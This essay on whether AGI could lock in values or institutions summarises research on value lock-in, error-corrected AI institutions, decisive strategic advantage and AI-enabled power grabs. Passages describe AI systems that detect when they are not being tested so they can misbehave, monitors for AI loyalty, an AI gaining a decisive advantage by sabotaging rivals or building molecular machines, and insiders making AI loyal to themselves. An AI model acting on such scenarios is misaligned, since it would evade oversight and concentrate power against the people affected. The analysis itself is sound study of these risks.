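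To fix humanity's future, the singularity's builders would need both leverage over some feature of the world and the foresight to know how their choices would affect it. Foresight alone isn't enough, since an astronomer can predict an eclipse but can't delay it. Having both is hard, because a world in which a small group's choice can change everything is also sensitive to the group's mistakes and to what its rivals do. The builders would have the best chance of fixing something broad, such as whether the world ends up with one government or many. They might be able to foresee and decide that without knowing what the laws would be.

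## How values or institutions could be made to last indefinitely

A choice made at a sensitive moment matters in the long run only if nobody undoes it later. Many founders of empires and churches hoped that their work would last for ever, and later generations ended or transformed most of it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could change this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make three claims about a world that has AGI:

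1. People could store a very detailed specification of values for as long as they liked without losing any of it.
2. With enough investment, they could build an institution out of AI systems that competently pursues those values until something outside stops it, or until the values themselves imply that it should stop.
3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the power to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years.

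Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, argued that an AGI with stable goals could fix those goals permanently. He thought that if machines did almost all the work, such goals could largely determine how the world develops.

These claims are about what is possible, though not necessarily as soon as AGI arrives, since AI with the right stabilising features might take longer to develop. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that values could be stored and that an already dominant institution could be defended, but they are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to the values. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every way an AI system's goals might change.

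### What ended past regimes

Their case begins with the reasons why governments have not lasted.

| What ended or changed past regimes | Example | How AGI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New Soviet leaders had different views from the old ones | AI systems don't age, and spare copies survive accidents and assassinations |
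| New technology and social change | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | A coalition with enough loyal AI systems could stay ahead of any group that a new technology favoured |
| Revolt with help from inside the regime | The army joins a coup or lets it happen | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers, police and officials |
| Revolt that the regime's supporters oppose | A revolution defeats the army | The regime is far too strong for the population to overthrow |

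Foreigners can also change a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

Caplan also thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. A ruler who can't die of old age can still lose a war or face a coup. So removing one cause of change makes little difference if the others remain, and the argument works only if AGI removes nearly all of them together.

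Even with AGI, somebody would have to unite the world to remove foreign rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that this would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it. They add that a world government has not been technologically possible for very long, so we can infer little from its absence so far.

### Copying without errors

Scribes who copied books by hand made mistakes, and later scribes copied those too. Computers can avoid this by storing several copies of the information and comparing them.

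Suppose a computer stores one bit (a 0 or a 1) in three places. At regular checks it accepts whatever the majority of the copies contain and repairs any copy that differs. Let p be the chance that a given copy has gone wrong since the last check. The vote fails if exactly two copies are wrong, which has a chance of 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has a chance of p³. The total is

3p² − 2p³.

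If p is 0.001, the vote fails about 3 times in a million, compared with 1,000 times in a million for a single copy.

Three copies still aren't enough for very long periods. With one check a year for a million years, the vote would have about a 95% chance of failing at least once. Five copies reduce that to about 1%, and seven to about 1 in 29,000. Computers can protect calculations similarly by doing each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. A calculation of w steps then takes work proportional to w log w, which is manageable even when w is huge.

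These figures are correct only if the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance per check that a single cause corrupts every copy. The vote then fails at least that often, which is more than 30 times the earlier figure, and adding more copies can't bring the failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that errors in different copies can fairly be treated as independent when small hardware faults cause them, but not when larger events do, such as a meteor hitting the computer. They propose keeping copies in many parts of the world, and eventually in space. Distance protects against meteors and earthquakes, but not against a faulty update sent to every site or a hacker who finds a weakness that all the sites share. The researchers name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need.

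Correlated errors are an even bigger problem when the copies are minds. If a bad argument persuades one AI judge, it will also persuade two identical judges, and all three will vote for the wrong answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest using judges with slightly different backgrounds. That would make their errors less alike, but it would also give them more to disagree about, including what the institution's values mean.

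### A constitution with its authors on call

The meaning of a text can change even when its wording is copied perfectly. The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution has protected people against unreasonable searches since 1791. In 1928 the Supreme Court ruled that tapping a telephone line outside a house was not a search, but in 1967 it ruled that secretly recording someone in a public phone box was. Error correction would not have detected this change, because the wording of the amendment had stayed the same.

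Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that a future institution could preserve its founders' minds as well as their writings. It could keep whole-brain emulations of the founders, which are detailed copies of their brains that run on computers, or an AI system that had spent a long time asking the founders how their rules should apply in difficult cases. The institution could then ask what its founders would have thought of a new technology, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible.

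In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill turns this into a procedure for a single dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent:

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give it the power to do so, either by letting it run the country or by making every military and police AI obey the constitution and consult it in disputes.
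3. Store copies of it in many places.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the working systems, which learn as they go, still have their original goals.

He compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the American Constitution means.

Stored copies of Hamilton and Madison would not always agree. In 1791 Hamilton advised President Washington that Congress had the power to create a national bank, while Madison told the House of Representatives that it did not. In 1816, as president, Madison signed the law that created a second national bank. An institution that asked a stored copy whether Congress had this power would therefore get an answer that depended on which man it had copied and in which year.

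A preserved judge also has to learn about the current world before ruling on it. Someone would have to explain telephones to Madison, for example, and the explanation may affect his ruling. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman treat a judgment that depends on the order of the arguments as a sign of drift. They suggest waking many copies of the original, giving each a different summary, and having them compare their conclusions. Less-informed copies could also question the better-informed ones to check whether the latter had abandoned a rule that the original never wanted broken. They admit that some arbitrariness might remain.

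This procedure could make the institution stable by giving every question one definite answer, and the same answer whenever anyone asked again. But on questions the founders never considered, the answer may depend as much on whoever designed the briefings as on the founders.

### Keeping AI systems loyal

Error correction makes sure that a program runs as written, but an AI system's goals may change even when it does. People's values change when they go hungry, grow old, feel social pressure or hear a new argument. We probably evolved to change in these ways because it was useful to our ancestors, so developers who understood how training forms an AI system's goals might be able to avoid much of this change. Learning is harder to avoid, because no system can act competently in a changing world without it. If an AI system's goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as ours seem to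 be, new knowledge may change them.

A goal also depends on concepts that can change. Before the 1960s, doctors generally considered people dead once their hearts had permanently stopped. After machines could keep a patient's blood circulating and lungs working, many countries added a definition of death based on brain function. A machine given the goal in 1950 of protecting living people would have had to either keep the old definition or adopt the new one.

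Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several safeguards. The institution could frequently reset its AI systems to a well-tested earlier state. For jobs that need long experience, systems with less exposure to new ideas could monitor the experienced ones and block any catastrophic action. The institution could also test copies of these systems in thousands of simulated situations and examine their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

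Testing can miss an AI system that plans to misbehave only when it sees something its testers can't produce, such as the prime factors of a particular enormous number. Finding the factors may be practically impossible, but checking them takes a single multiplication, so the system could detect that it wasn't in a test. Supervisors could watch the system closely whenever such an input appeared or, with good enough tools, look for the plan inside it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for such tools could eventually make its AI systems highly transparent.

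They also argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. It would need AI of only roughly human ability. It could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive. And it might accept an AI system whose values were only close to its own if the alternative was an imperfect handover to each new human generation. If nobody solves even this version, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, rather than ordinary human politics continuing.

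Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, object that leaders who rely on AI agents to put down resistance may come into conflict with those agents. Poor AI agents, for example, might want the state to redistribute wealth. This is a good reason to doubt that any particular dictator's plan would work. It doesn't refute *AGI and Lock-in*, which assumes that the institution has solved alignment and doesn't estimate how likely that is.

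If all these safeguards failed, an institution could refuse to consider difficult questions. When its AI judges couldn't agree, it could choose a safe but mediocre option and avoid giving them that question again. It could go further and stop philosophy or all technological progress. That would make drift very unlikely, but an institution that stopped progress too early might never learn how to leave Earth, where the ageing Sun will probably kill all complex life in one to two billion years.

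Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that moral views might converge as people reflect on them. If that happens, only institutions that refused to think about some questions could keep different values.

### Disasters and rivals

Natural disasters are a fairly small threat to such an institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance that such disasters will cause human extinction or permanent collapse this century. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions are dangerous to us mainly because they raise dust that blocks the sunlight crops need. AI systems with nuclear power or a few years' stored energy could keep running until the dust cleared.

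Intelligent opponents are more dangerous. Here the argument assumes a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic superiority, can make as many loyal AI systems as it needs, and tries to stay in power. At the extreme, it could assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. Around the clock, that is about $88,000 per person per year, or $700 trillion for eight billion people, which is about seven times what the world produced that year. If the price fell by a factor of 100, the bill would be about 7% of that output. (The price of computing has fallen by a factor of somewhere between 6 and 300 per decade.)

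The institution probably wouldn't need to watch everyone so closely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't yet control. An alien civilisation could still defeat it, but the three expect first contact to be billions of years away.

Goldstein and Salib reply that no institution in history has been dominant in this sense. They therefore think whether values become locked in depends mainly on politics and law, not technology. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist partly to stop anyone from gaining such dominance, and it is unclear why the many groups in a free society would agree to it.

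*AGI and Lock-in* offers one possible reason. Groups that don't trust each other could design AI systems together to enforce a compromise, which would let them make promises that neither side could later break. Goldstein and Salib answer that people already have contracts, laws and elections, which bind them for different lengths of time, and may not want anything stronger. That is plausible inside a country with working courts, but less so between nuclear powers, which have no court above them and may each fear that the other will break a treaty once strong enough to do so. But even they might prefer a 50-year treaty to a permanent one.

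If no one becomes dominant, several long-lived institutions may compete. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether natural selection would then take over, leaving the future no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. Some of these institutions might also want to create successors with different values. MacAskill's main answer in *Persistent Path-Dependence* is that defence might become much easier than attack, so each power could keep its territory indefinitely even if a rival was stronger. He acknowledges that attackers eventually overcame past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, so whether defence stays easier depends on the technology that exists once nothing important is left to invent.

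### Whether anyone would do it

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give several reasons why people might try to make an institution permanent, but don't estimate how likely this is. Some dictators have wanted to control the future after their deaths. Supporters of democracy might want to protect human rights permanently, or ensure that nobody ever uses weapons that could end civilisation. If AGI makes the world extremely rich, people could pay for stability and still live in luxury. AGI may also speed up wars and political upheavals so much that institutions need to be far more stable just to last through their leaders' lifetimes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see getting rival powers to agree as a much bigger obstacle than cost.

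They leave open whether the future is contingent, partly because almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change. They also allow that lasting stability might not take much deliberate effort. If people stopped dying, inventors had nothing major left to invent, and AI systems served every set of values equally well, values might settle down and the world might become locked in without anyone deciding that it should.

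Permanence could also come in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Longer terms wouldn't be enough by themselves, and the leaders would also have to get better at holding on to power. If each stage has a 10% chance of failing, the regime has less than an even chance of completing seven of them, which would take 1,270 years. If instead the chance of failure halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of never failing.

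Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that locking in bad values could be a catastrophe comparable to extinction, but some permanence may be needed to keep bad values out. They also say that repeatedly resetting and testing human minds would be a serious wrong, and that doing this to artificial minds might be one too. They discuss these methods because unscrupulous people might use them.

### Long lives, treaties and space

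In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes several other ways values could last. The simplest is for the people who hold them to stay alive. He imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that this plan could fail because people's goals are partly about themselves. Each copy of Stalin would presumably want to be the Stalin in charge, and the original had a long record of killing colleagues he saw as rivals. For the plan to work, someone would have to change the copies to care more about the regime than about themselves.

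People could also choose the values of those who come after them. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, and their designers could decide what those systems want. A dictator who designed his subjects to love him wouldn't need secret police. Parents in a free society might do something similar if they could choose their children's moral views. MacAskill worries that this would end moral progress, which may depend on new generations growing up without all the beliefs of the old one. Adults could also make their own beliefs permanent. A zealot might choose never to doubt his religion again, and others might face social pressure to make themselves permanently unable to consider an offensive opinion.

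These methods don't require a world government or even a plan. If a billion people each made their own values permanent, the resulting mixture might last forever, although no small group would have chosen it.

Two countries could also sign a treaty and agree that every military and police AI on both sides would enforce it. Each country would have to inspect the other's systems to check this, which nobody can yet do reliably. MacAskill thinks both sides might gain from such a treaty because it could spare them a war.

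Space settlement could have lasting effects even if nobody aimed at permanence. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever reaches one first may be able to keep it indefinitely. The race to claim them could also be short. MacAskill estimates that the energy the Sun gives out in minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival.

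Goldstein and Salib answer that the first owners won't necessarily remain the owners. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous advantages, and neither dominates world markets today. Even two civilisations that both want as much of the universe as possible could gain from trade, since one might be better at building engines and the other at building computers.

That is a good argument that the first division of space need not be final, but the first division would still matter. An owner who sells a star gets paid for it, so early owners stay rich even if the stars change hands. Standard Oil also lost its dominance partly because the American government broke it up in 1911, whereas a company that owned a galaxy it could easily defend might have no government above it.

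### Assistants that hold people to their old values

Values might also persist because of the AI assistants that people use every day. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explores this with a mathematical model. All three researchers work at Google DeepMind, which builds such assistants. Their simulations usually have 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. A list of 60 numbers represents each person's values, with 40 for matters that concern the whole society and 20 for those that concern a local group.

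The model follows three such lists for each person: V, the person's values; M, the assistant's picture of those values; and E, the values that would best suit current conditions. At every step, the person's values change by

α(M − V) + w(E − V),

plus a pull towards the average of the person's friends and a small random change. The number w measures how quickly the person learns from experience. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but its authors admit that this isn't the usual meaning, and that α could also be seen as the assistant's influence. The assistant updates its picture by moving it a fraction λ of the way towards V. M is therefore always somewhat out of date, and the assistant pulls the person back towards an earlier self.

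In the model, a person without friends ends up (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind conditions that change at a steady speed. The table uses the paper's default settings for λ (0.1) and w (0.05). Its last column, calculated from the same equations, shows how long a person takes to close half the gap after one sudden change.

| Assistant's influence (α) | Steps behind steadily changing conditions | Steps to make up half of a sudden change |
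|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | about 14 |
| 0.1 | 40 | about 25 |
| 0.5 | 120 | about 80 |

An assistant that learns faster does less harm. If α is 0.5 but λ is also 0.5, the person is only 40 steps behind.

People in the model don't notice the problem because they decide how much to use an assistant by how well it matches them rather than the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". In one simulation, they changed conditions drastically at step 30. People with weak assistants soon recovered, but those with strong ones kept using them heavily and were still badly adapted when the simulation ended at step 150.

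The effect is worse if institutions follow public opinion. Suppose institutions move towards people's average values at the same rate as people learn. Without any pull from assistants, society as a whole then changes at half the speed it otherwise would. With an α of 0.1 it changes at a third of that speed, and with an α of 0.5 at a seventh. The paper calls this "double stagnation".

Most of these results show a delay in adopting new values rather than permanent lock-in, although Tomašev and colleagues describe them as a lock-in risk. In their equations, people always reach the new values eventually after a single sudden change, provided the assistant keeps learning. A more lasting effect appears in a version where developers give all assistants the same fixed values, which keep pulling everyone in the same direction and make local cultures more alike. This version is the closest to the claim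 that builders could shape the future, although people's own experience still pulls against the developers' values.

The paper's remedy is to weaken the assistant's influence, and speed up its learning, whenever its user's values are far from those that suit current conditions. A real assistant would have to guess which values those are. The model also assumes that adapting to current conditions is good for people. The authors acknowledge that if a society were abandoning human rights, an assistant that held its users to their old values might protect them. The results come only from equations and simulated people who never die or have children, so they don't cover changes between generations.

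### Undoing it on purpose, and how much would be fixed

People who worry about permanence can try to make arrangements reversible. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying space settlement and restricting attempts to grab resources beyond Earth. The contents list of Forethought's *better futures* series includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. AI systems could in principle enforce an end date as reliably as any other rule, for example by refusing to carry out a treaty after 20 years. But leaders who wanted to stay in power would have a strong reason to change that rule before the end date.

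Goldstein and Salib see democracy as the best protection against lasting mistakes. Voters don't need to know which policy is best if they can tell when things are going badly and remove the government. Long-lived dictators would make that power even more valuable. But a vote can reverse a policy only if those who control the police and army accept the result. If AI systems controlled both, someone would have to make them loyal to election results, using much the same methods that would make them loyal to a dictator. A society may therefore have to make elections permanent so that it can keep changing its other policies.

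Most of these arrangements would support only the weak version of the fixing claim, because they would settle some values or institutions but not every outcome. MacAskill is more interested in whether values last than whether a particular regime does, and he includes values that contain instructions for their own development. Goldstein and Salib add that fixed values might do less harm than people fear if markets and elections still worked, because markets can serve even selfish people well. They admit this is less reassuring to anyone who thinks a good life involves more than getting what you want.

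How much an institution fixes also depends on how strongly it guards against change. If it allows research and debate, it has to accept some risk that its values will drift. It could stop all research to protect its values, but that would also fix many things it may not care about, including which diseases have a cure.

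## Whether a small group could gain that power

Most ways of making values permanent need someone with the power to impose them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that most of the world's powers agree to set up a dominant institution, so they don't have to explain how a small group could take control of one. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* contains the best-known explanation. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised the relevant chapter for an online reading group. In it, Bostrom asks whether one AI project could gain a decisive advantage over the whole world. The argument runs roughly as follows:

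1. AI systems become good enough to do much of the research that improves AI.
2. The project that gets there first speeds up, while its rivals continue at the old pace until they get there too.
3. A small lead therefore grows into a large one.
4. The leader uses its lead to stop anyone from catching up, and becomes a singleton.

How much the leader speeds up depends on whether AI gets better at finding improvements faster than they get harder to find. Bostrom expects a leader to hold its rivals back, especially in technologies that matter for its own security.

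A singleton could also form without a decisive lead. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations. Countries might agree to unite to end arms races, perhaps after a terrible war, much as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. In that case no small group would have chosen the result, so you can expect a singleton, as Bostrom does, and still reject the claim that the builders could fix humanity's future.

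### From a four-month lag to a forty-month gap

In the historical cases Bostrom considered, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. Suppose two companies progress at the same pace, with one four months behind the other, and each company's research becomes ten times as fast once its AI reaches a certain threshold. The table shows each company's position relative to that threshold, in months of progress at the old pace.

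| Months since the leader reached the threshold | Leader's position | Follower's position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | −3 | 13 |
| 2 | 20 | −2 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 12 | 120 | 80 | 40 |

By the time the follower reaches the threshold, the leader has done work that would have taken 40 months at the old pace. The gap then stops growing, because both companies are equally fast again. The follower is still only four months behind in calendar time, so in four months it will be able to do whatever the leader can do today.

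Once both companies are working at the new pace, the gap equals the lag multiplied by the speed-up. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a case in which a seven-day lead grows into a technological gulf, and the leading AI can shut down or restrict any competitor it likes. A tenfold speed-up would turn a seven-day lead into only 70 days, while a speed-up of about a thousand would turn it into 19 years. Yudkowsky does assume a large jump in ability towards the end.

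The table also assumes that the leader's success doesn't help the follower. But suppose the leader rents out its AI, and the follower immediately works five times as fast by using it. The follower then reaches the threshold after 24 days instead of four months, and the gap never exceeds eight months of old-pace progress. So a leader that wants to dominate has to give up most of its sales, at a time when it probably needs money for chips. Grace doubts that companies will treat this as a strategic choice. She expects circumstances to make either selling or hoarding obviously better, and points out that a lone inventor of writing would have been foolish to keep it secret in the hope of seizing power.

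Theft could close the gap even faster. One of Grace's readers noted that a country that leaves a joint nuclear project has to build reactors and find fissile material, whereas one that leaves a joint AI project may only need to steal some thumb drives. (It would still need enough chips to run what it stole.)

### When the gap would give control

Forty months is roughly the time between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. A company that had the newer model while everyone else had the older one would have an enormous advantage in writing software and finding security flaws. But a country with GPT-4 and nuclear missiles could still deter an attack.

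Some contests depend on relative strength. Defenders of computer networks, for example, do worse the further they fall behind their attackers. Deterrence depends less on relative strength, because a country that can destroy its enemy's cities doesn't lose that ability just because the enemy has become cleverer. To overcome deterrence, the leader would need a specific capability, such as a way to find every missile submarine at once, which forty months of extra progress might or might not provide.

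The leader also has to build what it invents. A design for missile defence is not much use if the factory takes two years and the follower reaches the threshold in four months. Yudkowsky supposes that the AI can bypass ordinary factories. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which work within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to make molecular machines, which build everything else. Nobody knows whether that would work. Without such a shortcut, the leader would have to rely on what it can do with software, and the best use of its four months might be to sabotage the follower's research. If that kept the follower from ever reaching the threshold, the follower would not speed up and would keep falling further behind.

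### The American nuclear monopoly

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, Anders Sandberg asked what it would take for a technology to be "dominant", so that its first owner had practically unlimited power over everyone else. He gave four conditions:

- No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple measures such as hiding.
- The owner is so far ahead that it can prevent anyone else from developing something similar.
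- The owner can detect attempts to do so.
- The owner is clearly willing to use it for domination, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

Sandberg thought nuclear weapons had failed this test, because the United States couldn't control their development worldwide. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted 49 months. In calendar time, that head start was far longer than the four months in the table.

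The monopoly met none of the four conditions fully. America had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and Soviet defences could have shot down some of the aircraft carrying them. Washington proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused, and the Americans did nothing to enforce it. Detection was also poor. In 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and the Americans learned of the test only afterwards, when their aircraft found the fallout. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy.

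The Americans also weren't willing to use the bomb to dominate other countries. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it responded by flying in food and coal.

Grace's readers disagreed about whether a more ruthless United States could have dominated the world. One argued that it could have, by destroying some Soviet cities with its first few bombs and building more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to the Germans, so the loss of a few more cities might only have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. The second reader seems closer to the truth for 1945, when the United States had hardly any bombs. It had many more by 1949, and I am not confident either way about that year.

 

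AI differs from the bomb in ways that could make world domination easier or harder. Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence might look for secret laboratories and slow down rivals' research, which would help its owner meet the conditions on detection and prevention. But no other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons in 1945, while several could now if a country tried to dominate the world. If they expected to lose everything once the leader crossed the threshold, they would also have a strong reason to attack its data centres first.

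Sandberg doubted that superintelligence would meet his conditions, because he expected plenty of earlier research, early prototypes and competing groups. He also thought knowledge had become so specialised that a small group could hardly get ahead in every field. He guessed that the smallest group that could keep developing technology indefinitely was between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. AI that can do the work of specialists weakens the argument about specialisation, since a company could then run as many AI experts as its chips allow.

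### Slow people and slow institutions

The philosopher Max More, another of the 1998 commentators, accepted that superintelligence might appear suddenly but denied that it would transform the world overnight, expecting "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that it would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to achieve anything, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

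MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect people to lag behind, but see this as a danger. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that speeding up technology is like slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. A tenfold acceleration would be like living through ordinary technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They give the example of the American drug regulator, which held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give 15 days' notice.

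Slow institutions would delay a leader that needed permits, suppliers and customers, but the courts, parliaments and foreign governments that might stop it would be just as slow. This makes More's objection strong against the idea that a company could quickly come to dominate the world through business, but weaker against a seizure of power, which needs far fewer people to cooperate.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and within about two years the Aztec empire had fallen. One of Grace's readers offered this as an example of a decisive advantage. Others replied that smallpox killed many of the defenders and that local rebels joined the Spaniards in large numbers. So Cortés had to work through other people, as More would expect, but he still won. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, added that an AI might take over in a similar way, by advising one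 side in a war between people and ending up in charge afterward.

### Whether one project could outgrow the rest

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on a blog they shared, and later turned the exchange into a book. Both accepted that machines could eventually surpass people, but they disagreed about whether growth would be local or spread across many projects.

Yudkowsky argues that although knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the most advanced country doesn't pull further and further ahead, because ideas cross borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import other countries' discoveries. Our ancestors did pull further and further ahead of chimpanzees, because useful mutations in one species couldn't spread to the other. So whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the rest depends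 largely on whether improvements spread between projects, as ideas do between countries, or stay within one, as mutations do within a species.

He describes two extreme cases. Growth is most local if there are few leading projects, they keep their research secret, their systems are so different that an improvement to one is no use to another, and the leader finds a basic improvement that nobody else has. Growth is most distributed if many projects have similar systems and can trade improvements freely, so that each gets most of its progress from the others.

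Hanson thinks the local case is very unlikely. He regards intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made parts, so a project could out-innovate the whole world only by improving thousands of these parts faster than everyone else combined. He compares the idea to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry for himself and making the town bow down before it. Grace also quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice among reasonable overall designs make a huge difference.

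The history of large language models partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. One general method, training a large network on a large amount of text, improved performance at translation, programming and many other tasks at once. That counts against Hanson's picture of thousands of separate improvements. But the method soon spread to dozens of companies, as he would have predicted. Most leading models now have broadly similar designs, researchers move between employers, and developers can train a model on the outputs of a rival's model. In these respects AI companies are more like countries than species. Two of Yudkowsky's other conditions do hold, though. There are few leading projects, and they publish much less about their methods than they once did.

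Technologies normally spread, because their owners gain more by selling them widely. For a small group to beat everyone else, its technical lead has to outweigh its small size. In a guest note for Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to do so. That would give it the equivalent of $10 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of what the world produced in 2014. Becoming 1,000 times as productive would still leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

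Another reader objected that a project doesn't need to match the whole economy. It could aim at a carefully chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others produce. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize the assets of a company that had become dominant. But he did see one way a small project might suddenly become powerful. If AI research quickly became by far the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90% of them by value.

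Another objection is that coalitions would restrain any leader. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes this view in order to dispute it. On this view, AI will develop like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many projects, and other AI systems will always be only slightly less powerful than the best. The example of the two companies shows why the gap may not be slight. The follower did research just as well, only later, and still ended up 40 months of progress behind. Two followers that are each four months behind would still be behind after joining forces, although with twice as many chips they might catch up sooner.

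Even overwhelmingly capable AI would not necessarily give anyone a decisive advantage. Grace points out that if copies of one system worked for thousands of different customers, they might together be able to do far more than all of humanity, but they wouldn't act as a unit. She regards this as the usual outcome for a new technology.

### How close the developers are

GPT-4 had no clear rival for about a year after its release, but the lead has changed hands repeatedly since then. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 53 points on the Intelligence Index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, 2026). By the end of the month, a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, led with 58.

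Open models, whose files anyone can download, are further behind, but not hopelessly. *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points on the same index for its best open model in September. A gap in points doesn't convert directly into months, but release dates give some idea of how quickly open models can follow. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model with similar abilities in mathematics and programming.

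So a lag of about four months is realistic, and the leader may well change several times before anyone reaches the threshold. If one company gains a decisive advantage, which company it is could depend on something as minor as whose training run finished first. Public scores may understate the lead, because a company can use its best system internally before releasing it.

Fewer companies have large amounts of computing power than have the ability to train a good model. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, an average of about $180 billion each. Much of that money is for data centres. On Christiano's reasoning, a project with $180 billion to spend would need to become about 55 times as productive to reach $10 trillion, rather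 than 10,000 times. This understates the increase needed, since the money pays for buildings and chips that serve many customers. Still, the leading projects are now larger than the small team his estimate assumed.

Their size doesn't give any one of them control, because the others are almost as large. They also depend on suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features. A government that can cut off either supplier has some power over every developer, though a cutoff would take time to affect a developer that already has its chips.

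### Doing without other people's cooperation

More assumed that anyone who wants to change the world needs the help of many others. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this need. People who seize power have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. In August 1991, for example, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do those people's jobs and would obey one person, that person would no longer depend on people who might refuse.

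A small group could gain that power in more than one way. A head of government might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are loyal to him. People inside an AI company might secretly make systems loyal to themselves, which an army later buys. Or a small group might keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else has only weaker systems.

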